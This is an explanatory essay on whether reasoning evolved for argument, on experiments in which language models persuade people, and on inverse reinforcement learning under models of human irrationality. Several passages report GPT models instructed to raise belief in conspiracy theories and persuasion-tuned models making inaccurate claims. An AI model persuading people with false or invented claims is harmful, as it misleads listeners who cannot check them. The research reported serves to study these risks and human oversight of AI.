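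Participants had just said that "higher" and "lower" were equally likely, so under Bayes' rule they should have learned nothing about the source from such a message. Yet they trusted messages more when the messages favoured their own political party. Prior beliefs can't easily explain this, so at least some of people's distrust of unwelcome evidence seems to be real bias. But many of the classic experiments, including the one on the death penalty, cannot show how much of that distrust is bias.

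### Changing minds in conversation with AI

A human debater may lose patience or may not know the facts that would answer a particular person's reasons. Language models have neither problem, so they are useful for testing how far arguments can move people. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand studied 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their mind.

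Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. In follow-up experiments, the conversations largely stopped reducing belief when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. So the facts seem to have caused most of the change, even in people who are thought to be unmoved by them.

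*Confronting core issues* used the older model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's deeply held political views, where people might resist persuasion more. Participants became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, while tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. But the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

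*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, reports similar results from experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Models that argued for a candidate shifted voters' preferences and were less persuasive when they could not use facts. Some of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

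Costello and colleagues tested more directly whether people can be persuaded of falsehoods in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026). They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue either for or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. When the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

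These experiments are good evidence that people respond to reasons rather than simply clinging to what they already believe. But they also cast doubt on the idea that vigilant listeners filter out false information. Someone in a short conversation can often judge whether a claim would support a conclusion if it were true, but has little chance to check whether it is true. Ana and Ben could check the freezer, but a person who hears an invented statistic about a distant event usually can't verify it, and a good argument built on it will mislead them.

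### Checking a model that is usually right

People who use an AI system often see its answer before they form their own view, and that answer can become the belief they defend. This matters to developers who rely on people to supervise AI systems. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people could check a model they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

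In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They guessed, discussed the question with an OpenAI model and then answered again. The questions were chosen so that the model, when asked directly, was right on three of the four. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by accepting the model's direct answers.

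Each person had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and they got 72 of these 192 questions right, or about 38%. On the questions where the model was right, they must have scored about 82%, so they rejected almost a fifth of its correct answers. Because its correct answers were three times as common as its mistakes, they lost more by rejecting correct answers than they gained by fixing wrong ones. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model had itself supported the right answer during the conversation, so those corrections weren't really theirs.

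Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This kind of help fits the argumentative theory, because it gives people an argument against whichever answer they favour. These participants moved less towards the model's direct answer, and they did better on the questions it got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Overall, participants who read the arguments got 73% of answers right, compared with 69% for the other half, but their improvement from talking to the model was not reliably greater.

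The second study gave people more time and more money. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, they read the model's answer and explanation, which were again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions from the model that might help them check its answer. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Ten other people who researched the questions without AI also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than any of the 106 freelancers.

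Researching the model's answer made the freelancers more confident in it even when it was wrong, including in a group that earned $15 for every correct answer. It was reasonable to trust the model at first, since it was usually right, but 20 minutes of careful checking should on average have lowered their confidence in its wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims, whether or not its conclusion depended on them. An explanation can contain five true statements and one mistake that invalidates its conclusion, and someone who expects it to be right may stop checking after confirming the first few statements.

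## Is argument what reasoning evolved for?

Experiments have found that people who think alone tend to collect reasons for what they already believe, and that people who disagree can often correct one another. The argumentative theory adds that reasoning evolved because it helped our ancestors argue. Someone could accept all the findings and still reject that claim, because the findings are about how people reason now.

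### What a claim about function asserts

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but it isn't the heart's biological function, because it doesn't explain why hearts evolved. So if reasoning evolved for argument, some of our ancestors must have inherited a greater ability to find and judge reasons, and left more descendants than others mainly because this ability helped them argue with other people.

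Nobody can directly observe what reasoning evolved for. Anthropologists have often seen people argue in small traditional societies, but Mercier and Sperber admit that there can hardly be archaeological evidence of early arguments. They rely instead on "signature effects", the strengths and weaknesses that reasoning should have if it evolved for argument.

Such evidence is indirect, because a trait can do well at a job it didn't evolve for. People read fluently, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, so reading must use abilities that evolved for other purposes, a kind of reuse biologists call *exaptation*. A trait can also seem to do badly because conditions have changed. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, make this point about the experiment in which people chose a large cockroach-shaped chocolate over a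 small heart-shaped one. Choosing the larger chocolate may be a mistake in a laboratory, but an ancestor who took the bigger meal despite its looks would have done well.

The psychologists John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky raised a more awkward problem in a commentary on the 2011 article. Mercier and Sperber had compared reasoning to the human foot, whose shape suits walking. Opfer and Sloutsky say that to show the foot is designed for walking, one must show that people would walk worse with a different foot, not just that walking strengthens the foot. Likewise, the theory needs evidence that better reasoning makes people more persuasive or harder to fool, not just that discussion improves reasoning. The experiments with printed arguments provide some, since sound arguments changed far more minds than unsound ones.

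### Other jobs reasoning might have evolved to do

The traditional view, that reasoning evolved to correct people's own intuitions, makes predictions about people who think alone, which experiments can test.

Another possibility is that reasoning evolved for planning. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, points out that learning from experience only lets an animal repeat what has worked before. Humans can also work out the consequences of something that has never happened. Since 1945, for instance, politicians have held back from using nuclear weapons, presumably because they can foresee the catastrophe. Mercier and Sperber reply that this foresight comes from imagination and mental simulation, which they don't count as reasoning. But a leader who imagines a nuclear war and decides against it *because* of what they imagined has acted on a reason. Mercier and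 Sperber's narrow definition of reasoning makes their theory clearer, but it excludes some of the best examples of useful solitary thought.

In 2016 the philosopher Andy Norman proposed that reasoning evolved to help people align their intentions. Hunters who disagree about which valley to search may need a shared plan more than they need the best one. His proposal is hard to distinguish from the argumentative theory, because a hunter who persuades the others to search the eastern valley has also aligned their intentions. The philosopher Keith Frankish suggests that people also use reasons to coordinate with their future selves. Someone who has decided to leave a job may rehearse the reasons to avoid wavering next week. Mercier and Sperber answer that natural selection would have solved this problem more simply by strengthening people's resolve. That is plausible, but natural selection often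 adapts what already exists instead of finding the simplest solution.

The cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles argues that people reason in public to show off their skill at catching lies and errors. He objects that natural selection can't favour reasoning for improving a group's shared knowledge, because that knowledge isn't a trait of any individual. Mercier and Sperber reply that they never relied on benefits to the group. In their account, speakers gain by being believed, and listeners gain by learning things. They also see reasoning as more a practical tool than a display, since people usually give the first passable argument that comes to mind, which is a poor way to impress anyone.

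Mercier and Sperber conceded more to the psychologist David Pietraszewski, who argues that people agree and disagree partly to show whose side they are on. If so, people should care about who is arguing as well as what is said. Mercier and Sperber had described polarisation mostly as a failure when people who already agree have to debate. They accepted that it probably serves the kind of function Pietraszewski describes, though this may not be a function of reasoning itself. They also added self-justification to their account in 2017. Argument is therefore one of several social uses of reasons, and few experiments separate them.

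### Would honest argument have paid?

The psychologist Robert Sternberg objects that persuading people is no help if you are wrong. If two people argue about whether there is a bear nearby, and the one who denies it argues brilliantly but then gets eaten, the skill has not helped them to reproduce. This is a good objection to the theory that reasoning serves only to persuade, but Mercier and Sperber also say that reasoning helps listeners to recognise good arguments. A good argument that there is a bear nearby could save the doubter's life.

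The harder question is why speakers would bother with good arguments if they could gain more by deceiving people. Let *a* be the chance that a listener accepts a sound argument, and *b* the chance that the listener accepts an unsound one. Let *T* be what the speaker gains if the listener accepts a useful truth, and *F* the gain from a useful falsehood. Leaving aside any punishment for lying, the truth pays better when

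a × T > b × F

In Trouche and colleagues' first experiment with disguised arguments, *a* was 59% and *b* was 34% among people who missed the trick. At those rates, a speaker would do better to deceive whenever the falsehood was worth more than about 1.7 times as much as the truth. The rates come from logic puzzles and sincere arguments, so they may not apply to skilled liars. But they suggest that judging arguments isn't enough to keep speakers honest, and that listeners must also remember who has misled them.

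In 2020 the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci raised a related objection to the theory's explanation of myside bias. The explanation assumes that people benefit when others come to share their beliefs, and Dogramaci argues that this is false. A forager who knows where the best berries grow may benefit if everyone else looks somewhere else. Natural selection should then have made people good at arguing for whatever they would benefit from others believing, whether or not they believe it themselves.

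Mercier and Sperber had partly accepted this in 2011, when they wrote that speakers argue for whatever it benefits them to have the audience believe. They added that speakers and listeners often both benefit from the truth, for example when they have to act together. The explanation therefore works for people with shared goals, but it doesn't explain why people should be biased towards their own beliefs when their interests conflict with other people's.

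An experiment by Christopher Wolfe and Anne Britt suggests that the bias can favor whichever side a person has to argue. They had students write essays for or against an unpopular proposal, and the essays were just as one-sided when the students disagreed with their assigned position. Wolfe also found that essays persuaded readers more when they mentioned the other side's arguments and rebutted them. If one-sidedness makes arguments weaker, it is an odd feature for reasoning to have if it evolved to persuade. Mercier and Sperber reply that the students had received ready-made arguments, and that essay-writing is a special skill. Waiting for objections may be reasonable in conversation, but it works less well when someone has only one chance to speak.

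### From public argument to private thought

Evans accepts that reasoning may have begun as argument, but thinks people later adapted it for thinking ahead and making decisions. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran offer a similar view, drawing on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The thought "I could take the early train, but then I'd miss breakfast" has the structure of a dialogue, but its function may be to help the thinker decide.

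Mercier and Sperber ask why private reasoning would take the form of an inner dialogue if its purpose were to make private decisions. A computer scientist writing a reasoning program for solitary use would probably not build in two debating voices. They consider the dialogue a sign that reasoning originally served argument with others, and doubt that its solitary uses ever became more important. But the form of a trait may show where it came from without showing what has kept it useful since. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran admit that their own view has trouble explaining myside bias, because a person who wants to make a good decision has no reason to look mainly for support for their own side.

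People may also learn to reason from the arguments around them. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn had middle-school students debate serious topics in writing over many months. At first they mostly stated their own views and ignored their opponents'. Later they looked for weaknesses in their opponents' claims, and on a new topic they wrote better individual essays than similar students at the same school. Mercier and Sperber reply that such training improves advanced skills, much as grammar lessons can help someone who already speaks fluently. Still, Kuhn's results show that practice with other people can change how someone reasons alone.

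Reviewers of the 2017 book disagreed over a similar issue. Sterelny, in *Why reason?*, finds the evolutionary case persuasive but doubts that reason is a *module*, a specialised mental mechanism with its own job. Chater and Oaksford (2018), in *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, agree that reasoning is better viewed as a type of intuition than as a separate system, but they too criticise the modular approach. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes also doubts that myside bias is an adaptation, and puts more weight on how culture shapes the way people argue.

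Sperber and Mercier (2018) reply in *Why a modular approach to reason?* that the usual objections apply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's strict idea of a module, not the looser one common in biology. The dispute matters less to the claim that reasoning evolved for argument than it may seem, because natural selection could have favoured good arguers whether they used one specialised mechanism or a combination of memory, language and learned habits. But if reasoning comes mostly from culture, it should vary more between societies and respond more to teaching.

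### Could any result count against the theory?

Santibáñez Yáñez (2012), in *Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, asks how people could have evolved to give each other good reasons if speakers make little effort and listeners often accept merely decent arguments. Mercier (2012), in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, replies that the theory distinguishes speakers, who want to convince, from listeners, who need to judge arguments fairly.

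The prediction that listeners judge arguments fairly can be tested, but Mercier weakens it. He writes that when people with a strong commitment reject a good argument, the cause may be other mechanisms, such as those that keep people consistent so that they don't look unreliable. He may well be right. But if accepting a good argument supports the theory, and rejecting one can be attributed to another mechanism, hardly any listener's response could refute it. A researcher would need a way to identify the other mechanism before seeing the result, perhaps by comparing public answers with anonymous ones.

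Mercier is more convincing when he argues that bad reasoning by individuals is stronger evidence against the traditional view than the success of groups. The traditional view never predicted that groups would do badly, but if reasoning evolved to correct intuitions, it should work when people are alone. He also admits that psychologists can publish findings of bad reasoning more easily than findings of good reasoning, so the published record probably makes solitary thinkers look worse than they are.

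### Does thinking longer correct the first answer?

On the traditional view, people who solve a tricky problem usually start with a tempting wrong answer and then correct it. Psychologists test this with the *two-response method*. Participants first answer under a short deadline while keeping something else in mind, such as a pattern of dots in a grid, which leaves them little time or working memory to deliberate. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like.

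Suppose that 100 people do this with the bat-and-ball problem, with the following results. The numbers are invented to show how the method works.

| First answer | Final answer | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 |
| Right | Right | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 |

Of the 36 people who ended up right, 24 (two thirds) were right from the start. Deliberation still raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 36, but it corrected only 12 of the 72 wrong first answers, or about 17%.

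In 2017, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys published experiments with syllogisms and base-rate problems. Most of the people whose final answer was right had also been right in their first answer, given under a deadline. In seven later studies of the bat-and-ball problem, they again found that many of those who solved it had done so on their first attempt. De Neys calls these quick, correct answers *logical intuitions*.

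Even people who get the answer wrong often seem to sense a problem. Most people say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark, although Noah did. Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*, report that people who made this mistake were less confident than when they answered ordinary questions correctly. This held even when a deadline and a memory task left them little chance to deliberate.

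More time doesn't reliably turn this doubt into a correct answer. Beucler and De Neys write that telling people to stop and think helps only slightly, and that even very large payments do little and sometimes make answers worse. In their large meta-analysis, longer thinking mostly helped people who already made few biased errors, while those who made the most gained little.

This counts against the idea that reasoning evolved mainly to correct intuitions, since it seems to help least where intuitions are worst. But people may fail to correct an answer because they lack the necessary knowledge, such as a rule of probability they never learned. Correct intuitions may also come from earlier reasoning. In 2021 Esther Boissin and colleagues found that after a short explanation of the bat-and-ball problem, many people could solve similar problems on their first, hurried attempt. A two-response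 experiment misses this earlier reasoning, which may have taken place in a classroom years before.

De Neys used some of this evidence against Mercier and Sperber in 2011. People take longer over problems in which logic conflicts with belief, and brain areas that detect conflict become active even when people answer wrongly. He concluded that people try to be logical even when they have no one to argue with. Edward Stupple and Linden Ball similarly noted that people spend longest on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which they could accept at once if they only wanted support for their beliefs. Mercier and Sperber reply that of course people try to be logical when the instructions tell them to, and that the more interesting result is that most of them fail. Both sides have a point, since people don't simply defend their first answer, but their own vague doubt is much less useful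 than another person who can say what is wrong.

### When giving reasons makes choices worse

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students had to list their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before they rated it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who gave no reasons. In a later study, Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons were more likely to choose a humorous poster over an art print, and were less satisfied with their choice when the researchers telephoned some weeks later.

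The results fit the theory, because people who have to give reasons may favour what they can easily put into words. It is easier to say that a jam is lumpy than to explain why it tastes good. But giving reasons doesn't always make judgments worse. In 2000 John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that it made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. Reasoning seems to help when people can break a question into parts, but to make their judgments about matters of taste worse.

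The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made the bolder claim that people make complicated choices better if they stop thinking about them. In his experiments, participants read descriptions of several cars or flats. Some then thought about the options for a few minutes, while others did a distracting puzzle. Those who did the puzzle picked the option with the most good features more often. Dijksterhuis attributed this to "unconscious thought".

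Other researchers had trouble repeating this result. Mercier and Sperber noted in 2011 that a 2008 meta-analysis had found no reliable advantage from distraction. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 people, many more than in most earlier experiments, and also found no benefit. The claim that unconscious thought makes better decisions has therefore not held up. Mercier and Sperber can still point out that in the 2008 analysis a few minutes of conscious thought did no better than choosing at once. But the task tests memory for a list of features as much as reasoning, so it is weak evidence about solitary thought in general.

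### What people achieve alone

Mathematical proof seems to be the clearest case of solitary reasoning that works. Andrew Wiles worked mostly in secret for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem and announced a proof in 1993. While checking the manuscript, his colleague Nick Katz asked about a step that turned out to have a serious gap. Wiles repaired it in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor.

Mercier and Sperber would stress Katz's question and the generations of mathematicians whose results Wiles used. They argue that great intellectual achievements are collective, and that criticising one's own ideas well is a rare skill, often acquired by learning to anticipate other people's objections. They also warn against judging reasoning by its successes. Darwin's persistence looks admirable because he was right about natural selection, but other people have defended false theories just as persistently.

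These are good reasons not to treat Wiles as typical, but he must still have found and corrected many of his own mistakes over seven years. Mathematics makes this easier than most subjects do, because people can often recognise when a step they wrote fails, and so do some of a critic's work themselves. Someone wondering whether a bypass will help a town has no such check, and can go on finding arguments for years without discovering that they are wrong.

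### If the evolutionary story is wrong

Experiments show that people are more critical of other people's arguments than of their own, and that groups whose members disagree but want the same answer outperform most individuals on logic puzzles. Both findings would hold, and a person with an important decision to make would still do well to look for a critic, even if reasoning evolved for planning or children learn most of it by arguing with their parents and friends.

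The claim that myside bias is a useful feature of reasoning would lose much of its support. Dividing a search between two people can be efficient whatever its history, but that doesn't show the bias exists because it is efficient. The bias might be a side effect of how memory works, since people who have thought of one reason tend to think of similar ones. We would also have less reason to expect the same bias in every society, or to expect it to resist training.

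The evidence counts more strongly against the traditional view than for the claim that reasoning evolved mainly for argument. People reasoning alone are poor at correcting their own mistakes, but we would expect that whether reasoning evolved to persuade people, to justify oneself or to show loyalty. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to find cases where the most persuasive reason differs from the one that best protects a reputation or pleases an ally, and see which one people give.

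## What goes wrong when a machine assumes that people choose rationally?

Whatever reasoning evolved for, people sometimes choose things that they don't want on reflection. This is a problem for engineers who build machines that learn people's goals from their behavior. A self-driving car, for instance, has to balance speed, comfort and safety, and it is hard to specify how much each should count. Engineers can instead record good drivers and have a computer work out which balance would explain their driving.

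This method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers give a program a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would produce it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces two aims to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000: to model how humans and animals learn, and to give a machine a goal to pursue. A goal is often shorter to describe than everything a person does, and it carries over better to new situations. For example, knowing that someone hates motorways is more useful for planning their trip to the airport than knowing their route to work.

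Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that engineers who only want to copy a person's behaviour don't need to infer the person's real goal. Inferring the real goal matters much more if the machine will make choices on the person's behalf.

### The noisy-rational model

To get from behaviour to goals, the machine needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *noisy-rational model*, in which people choose better options more often, but not always:

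P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the person comes closer to choosing the best option every time.

Suppose a dieter chooses between cake and fruit, and takes the cake on 80% of occasions. Dividing one probability by the other gives

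exp(β × (value of cake − value of fruit)) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

With β = 1, the machine infers that cake is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 units more than fruit. With β = 2, it would infer a difference of 0.69. The person's choices determine only β times the difference, so the size of the unit is arbitrary. But the sign of the difference is the same for any positive β, because in this model people more often choose the option they value more.

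If the dieter had resolved to eat fruit and kept giving in, the inference has the wrong sign, and a machine that did their shopping would buy cake. More data would make matters worse by narrowing the estimate around the wrong answer. After ten choices, eight of them cake, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 2.9, which still includes a preference for fruit. After a thousand choices in the same proportion, it runs from 1.2 to 1.5, which excludes that preference.

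The model treats errors as random, but many human errors repeatedly go in the same direction. It is popular anyway, partly because it is easy to use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also lists some theoretical justifications. For example, the model assumes as little as possible beyond certain facts about the observed behaviour, and it can describe someone who has to spend energy finding out which option is best.

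The same formula helps to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers so that the higher-scoring one in each pair is usually the one people preferred. For two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Developers still typically use it, according to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026). An assumption about how people choose therefore affects chatbots, separately from how the chatbots themselves model people.

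### Why behaviour can't settle the matter

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong showed in 2018 that a machine can't learn both what people want and how they go wrong from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The machine sees only the behaviour, so recovering the other two is like recovering two numbers from their product, since 12 could be 3 × 4, 2 × 6 or −3 × −4.

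Imagine a dieter who always eats fruit at home and cake at parties. The table lists four pairs that fit.

| How the person plans | What the person wants |
| --- | --- |
| Perfectly rationally, always taking the action with the highest reward | To do exactly what they do (each action they take scores 1, and any other scores 0) |
| Perfectly anti-rationally, always taking the action with the lowest reward | To do anything else (each action they take scores −1, and any other scores 0) |
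| By acting in a fixed way, whatever the rewards | Nothing (every action scores 0) |
| Mostly rationally, but giving in to temptation at parties | To eat healthily |

All four predict the same behaviour at every meal, so watching more meals won't separate them. Observing people in new environments can reduce some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one. Mindermann and Armstrong add that a machine with no assumptions about the planner has no safe option either, because whatever it does, its loss under some possible goal is at least half of the worst possible loss.

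When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one, a principle called Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour. Add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, and the program now produces the behaviour itself. One or two more short instructions turn the behaviour into any of the first three pairs in the table. For the rational pair, they are "score 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else" and "take the action with the highest score". So if *c* is the length of these additions,

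length of each of the three pairs ≤ length of the shortest possible pair + c

Since *c* is small, the three absurd pairs are among the simplest. A similar trick reverses any pair. For example, a short addition can turn a program for someone who wants to be healthy and plans fairly well into one for someone who wants to be unhealthy and plans badly in a way that produces the same behavior. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible goal from its opposite.

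Mindermann and Armstrong argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to distinguish mistakes from unusual tastes, and people do this differently depending on their culture and even on the order of the questions. The proof for the absurd pairs also has a loophole, because it assumes a programming language in which the added instructions are short. Someone could invent a contrived language in which the sensible pair had the shortest program.

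Neither point gives much reason to hope that enough data and a preference for simple explanations would reveal what people want. But people often agree when they judge each other's lapses, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions* and think that machines need them too. These assumptions concern which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. One might be that a choice someone regrets the next morning was probably a mistake. Anyone who programs a machine with such an assumption is making a judgement about people that can't be checked against the data.

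### Building the mistakes in

The most direct response is to include particular biases in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so they plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind on the thirtieth day and take the $100.

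Evans and colleagues applied this to simulated walks to lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth likes the same food but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer way round. The program used Bayes' rule to weigh many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise. In one test it was given three lunches by the same person, two at a doughnut shop and one at the café after a detour. It gave a probability of 59% that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, a slim majority (54%) also chose the café. Because the walks were simulated, neither answer could be checked against a real person's preference.

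Behaviour that looks like a lapse can have other causes. When Evans and colleagues didn't tell people what the walker knew, many guessed that the walker hadn't known a nearer shop was open, or had gone to a noodle shop and found it closed. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers the reverse case, in which the machine lacks information. A doctor's decision may look poor only because the hospital's records omit something the doctor saw. The paper's method finds the smallest change to the records that would make the decision look like the best one. *More Than Irrational* (2025) allows for imperfect memory, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows for people who are still learning how to get what they want.

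Even a machine with a correct model of a person's bias may not learn enough about their goals. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of a gym where joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to someone at home, so they join. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Someone who foresaw this would never join. Skalse and Abate proved that for people who discount this way, even an unlimited record of their behaviour generally leaves the goal too uncertain to work out the best plan for someone who discounts consistently over time. It is also unclear whether the machine should serve the person who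 joined or the one who went home, which raises the harder question of what they would want if they were perfectly rational.

### Limited planning as a general rule

A list of biases will always be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make the best use of limited time and computation. Such a machine would predict mistakes where good planning is hard, and would give more weight to decisions people had thought about longer. They think this could avoid the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong found, presumably because a person with limited time has no reason to spend it planning how to fail.

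Mindermann and Armstrong had considered a similar idea. They thought it extremely difficult in practice, and objected that it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. This is a good objection to asking what would have been rational for our ancestors, but a model can limit how far people plan ahead without assuming what their goals are. The dieter's choice of cake is still ambiguous, though. They may want fruit and find resisting cake too tiring, or they may just like cake, and both explanations fit a person with limited resources.

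*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of limited planning on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. The standard method assumes that people look ahead indefinitely, whereas the new one lets their foresight vary from moment to moment, between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds on the motorway. In unseen episodes, this raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65% for pedestrians and from 63% to 72% for drivers. However, better predictions don't show that the inferred goals are closer to the truth. The new method's reward function agreed with the standard one's, so the improvement seems to have come from a better account of how people planned rather than of what they wanted.

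### How mistakes can help

A perfectly rational person who prefers cake to fruit will always take the cake, whether the preference is slight or strong. Someone who sometimes errs reveals more about how strong the preference is, because they might take the cake 60% of the time if it is slight and 99% of the time if it is strong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that systematic biases can be informative in the same way.

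In one of their simulations, a driver with one of four possible sets of preferences merged into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their preferences. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to pass the car in front if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed about half of the information needed to identify their preferences. Chan and colleagues also compared eight kinds of irrationality with perfect rationality in simpler simulated worlds, and seven of them also made goals easier to infer when the bias had the right strength.

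These benefits depend on including the bias in the machine's model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had the machine assume noisy rationality instead, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. When it was given the kind of bias but not its strength, it often still did better than the noisy-rational model. But each simulated person had only one bias, whereas a real dieter may be impulsive, hungry and wrong about the calories at the same time.

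### Asking as well as watching

A machine can also ask people what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the noisy-rational model to comparisons, explicitly stated goals and ordinary language. If the dieter takes the cake but says they would rather eat fruit, the machine has some evidence that the choice was a lapse. Skalse and Abate recommend combining behaviour with other sources of information.

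The machine needs a separate assumption about how each kind of feedback relates to the person's goals. The dieter, for example, may say "fruit" because it sounds more respectable. The machine must also know what the alternatives were. Someone who takes cake when the fruit bowl is empty hasn't shown that they prefer cake to fruit. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) found that in the most extreme case, a mistake about a person's options can lead a machine to infer the opposite of what they want.

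### How accurate does the model of people have to be?

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong goal or a disastrous one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a tiny bias can cause a very large error in the inferred goal if someone deliberately designs the bias around the exact actions that the machine observes.

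They also proved a more hopeful result:

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of people

The model's error measures how far its predicted probabilities are from those of people's real choices, and *c* measures how precisely behaviour identifies the goal. The result requires behaviour to respond to goals in a fairly regular way. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further shouldn't make them return to vanilla. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple situations violate this condition.

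Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people steering a simulated spacecraft to a landing pad. The pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed they were experts would put the pad in the wrong place. As the researchers made the machine's model of the pilots more realistic, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. But the goal it had to infer was a single number, that position, which the researchers already knew.

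Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They proved that with the standard models, even the slightest error about how a person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can lead a machine to infer a badly wrong goal. Such errors can grow because discounting compounds. Suppose someone is only just willing to give up 1 unit of pleasure today for a treat in 20 years. The treat must be worth 1/0.95²⁰, or 2.8 units, if they discount by 5% a year, but only 1.8 if they discount by 3%.

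The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues ask about the average error, assuming there is enough information to identify the goal, while Skalse and Abate ask what a machine can guarantee for every possible goal. A low average error could be enough for a company that recommends films, but a machine that makes medical decisions for people who can't speak needs something closer to a guarantee, which the standard models don't provide.

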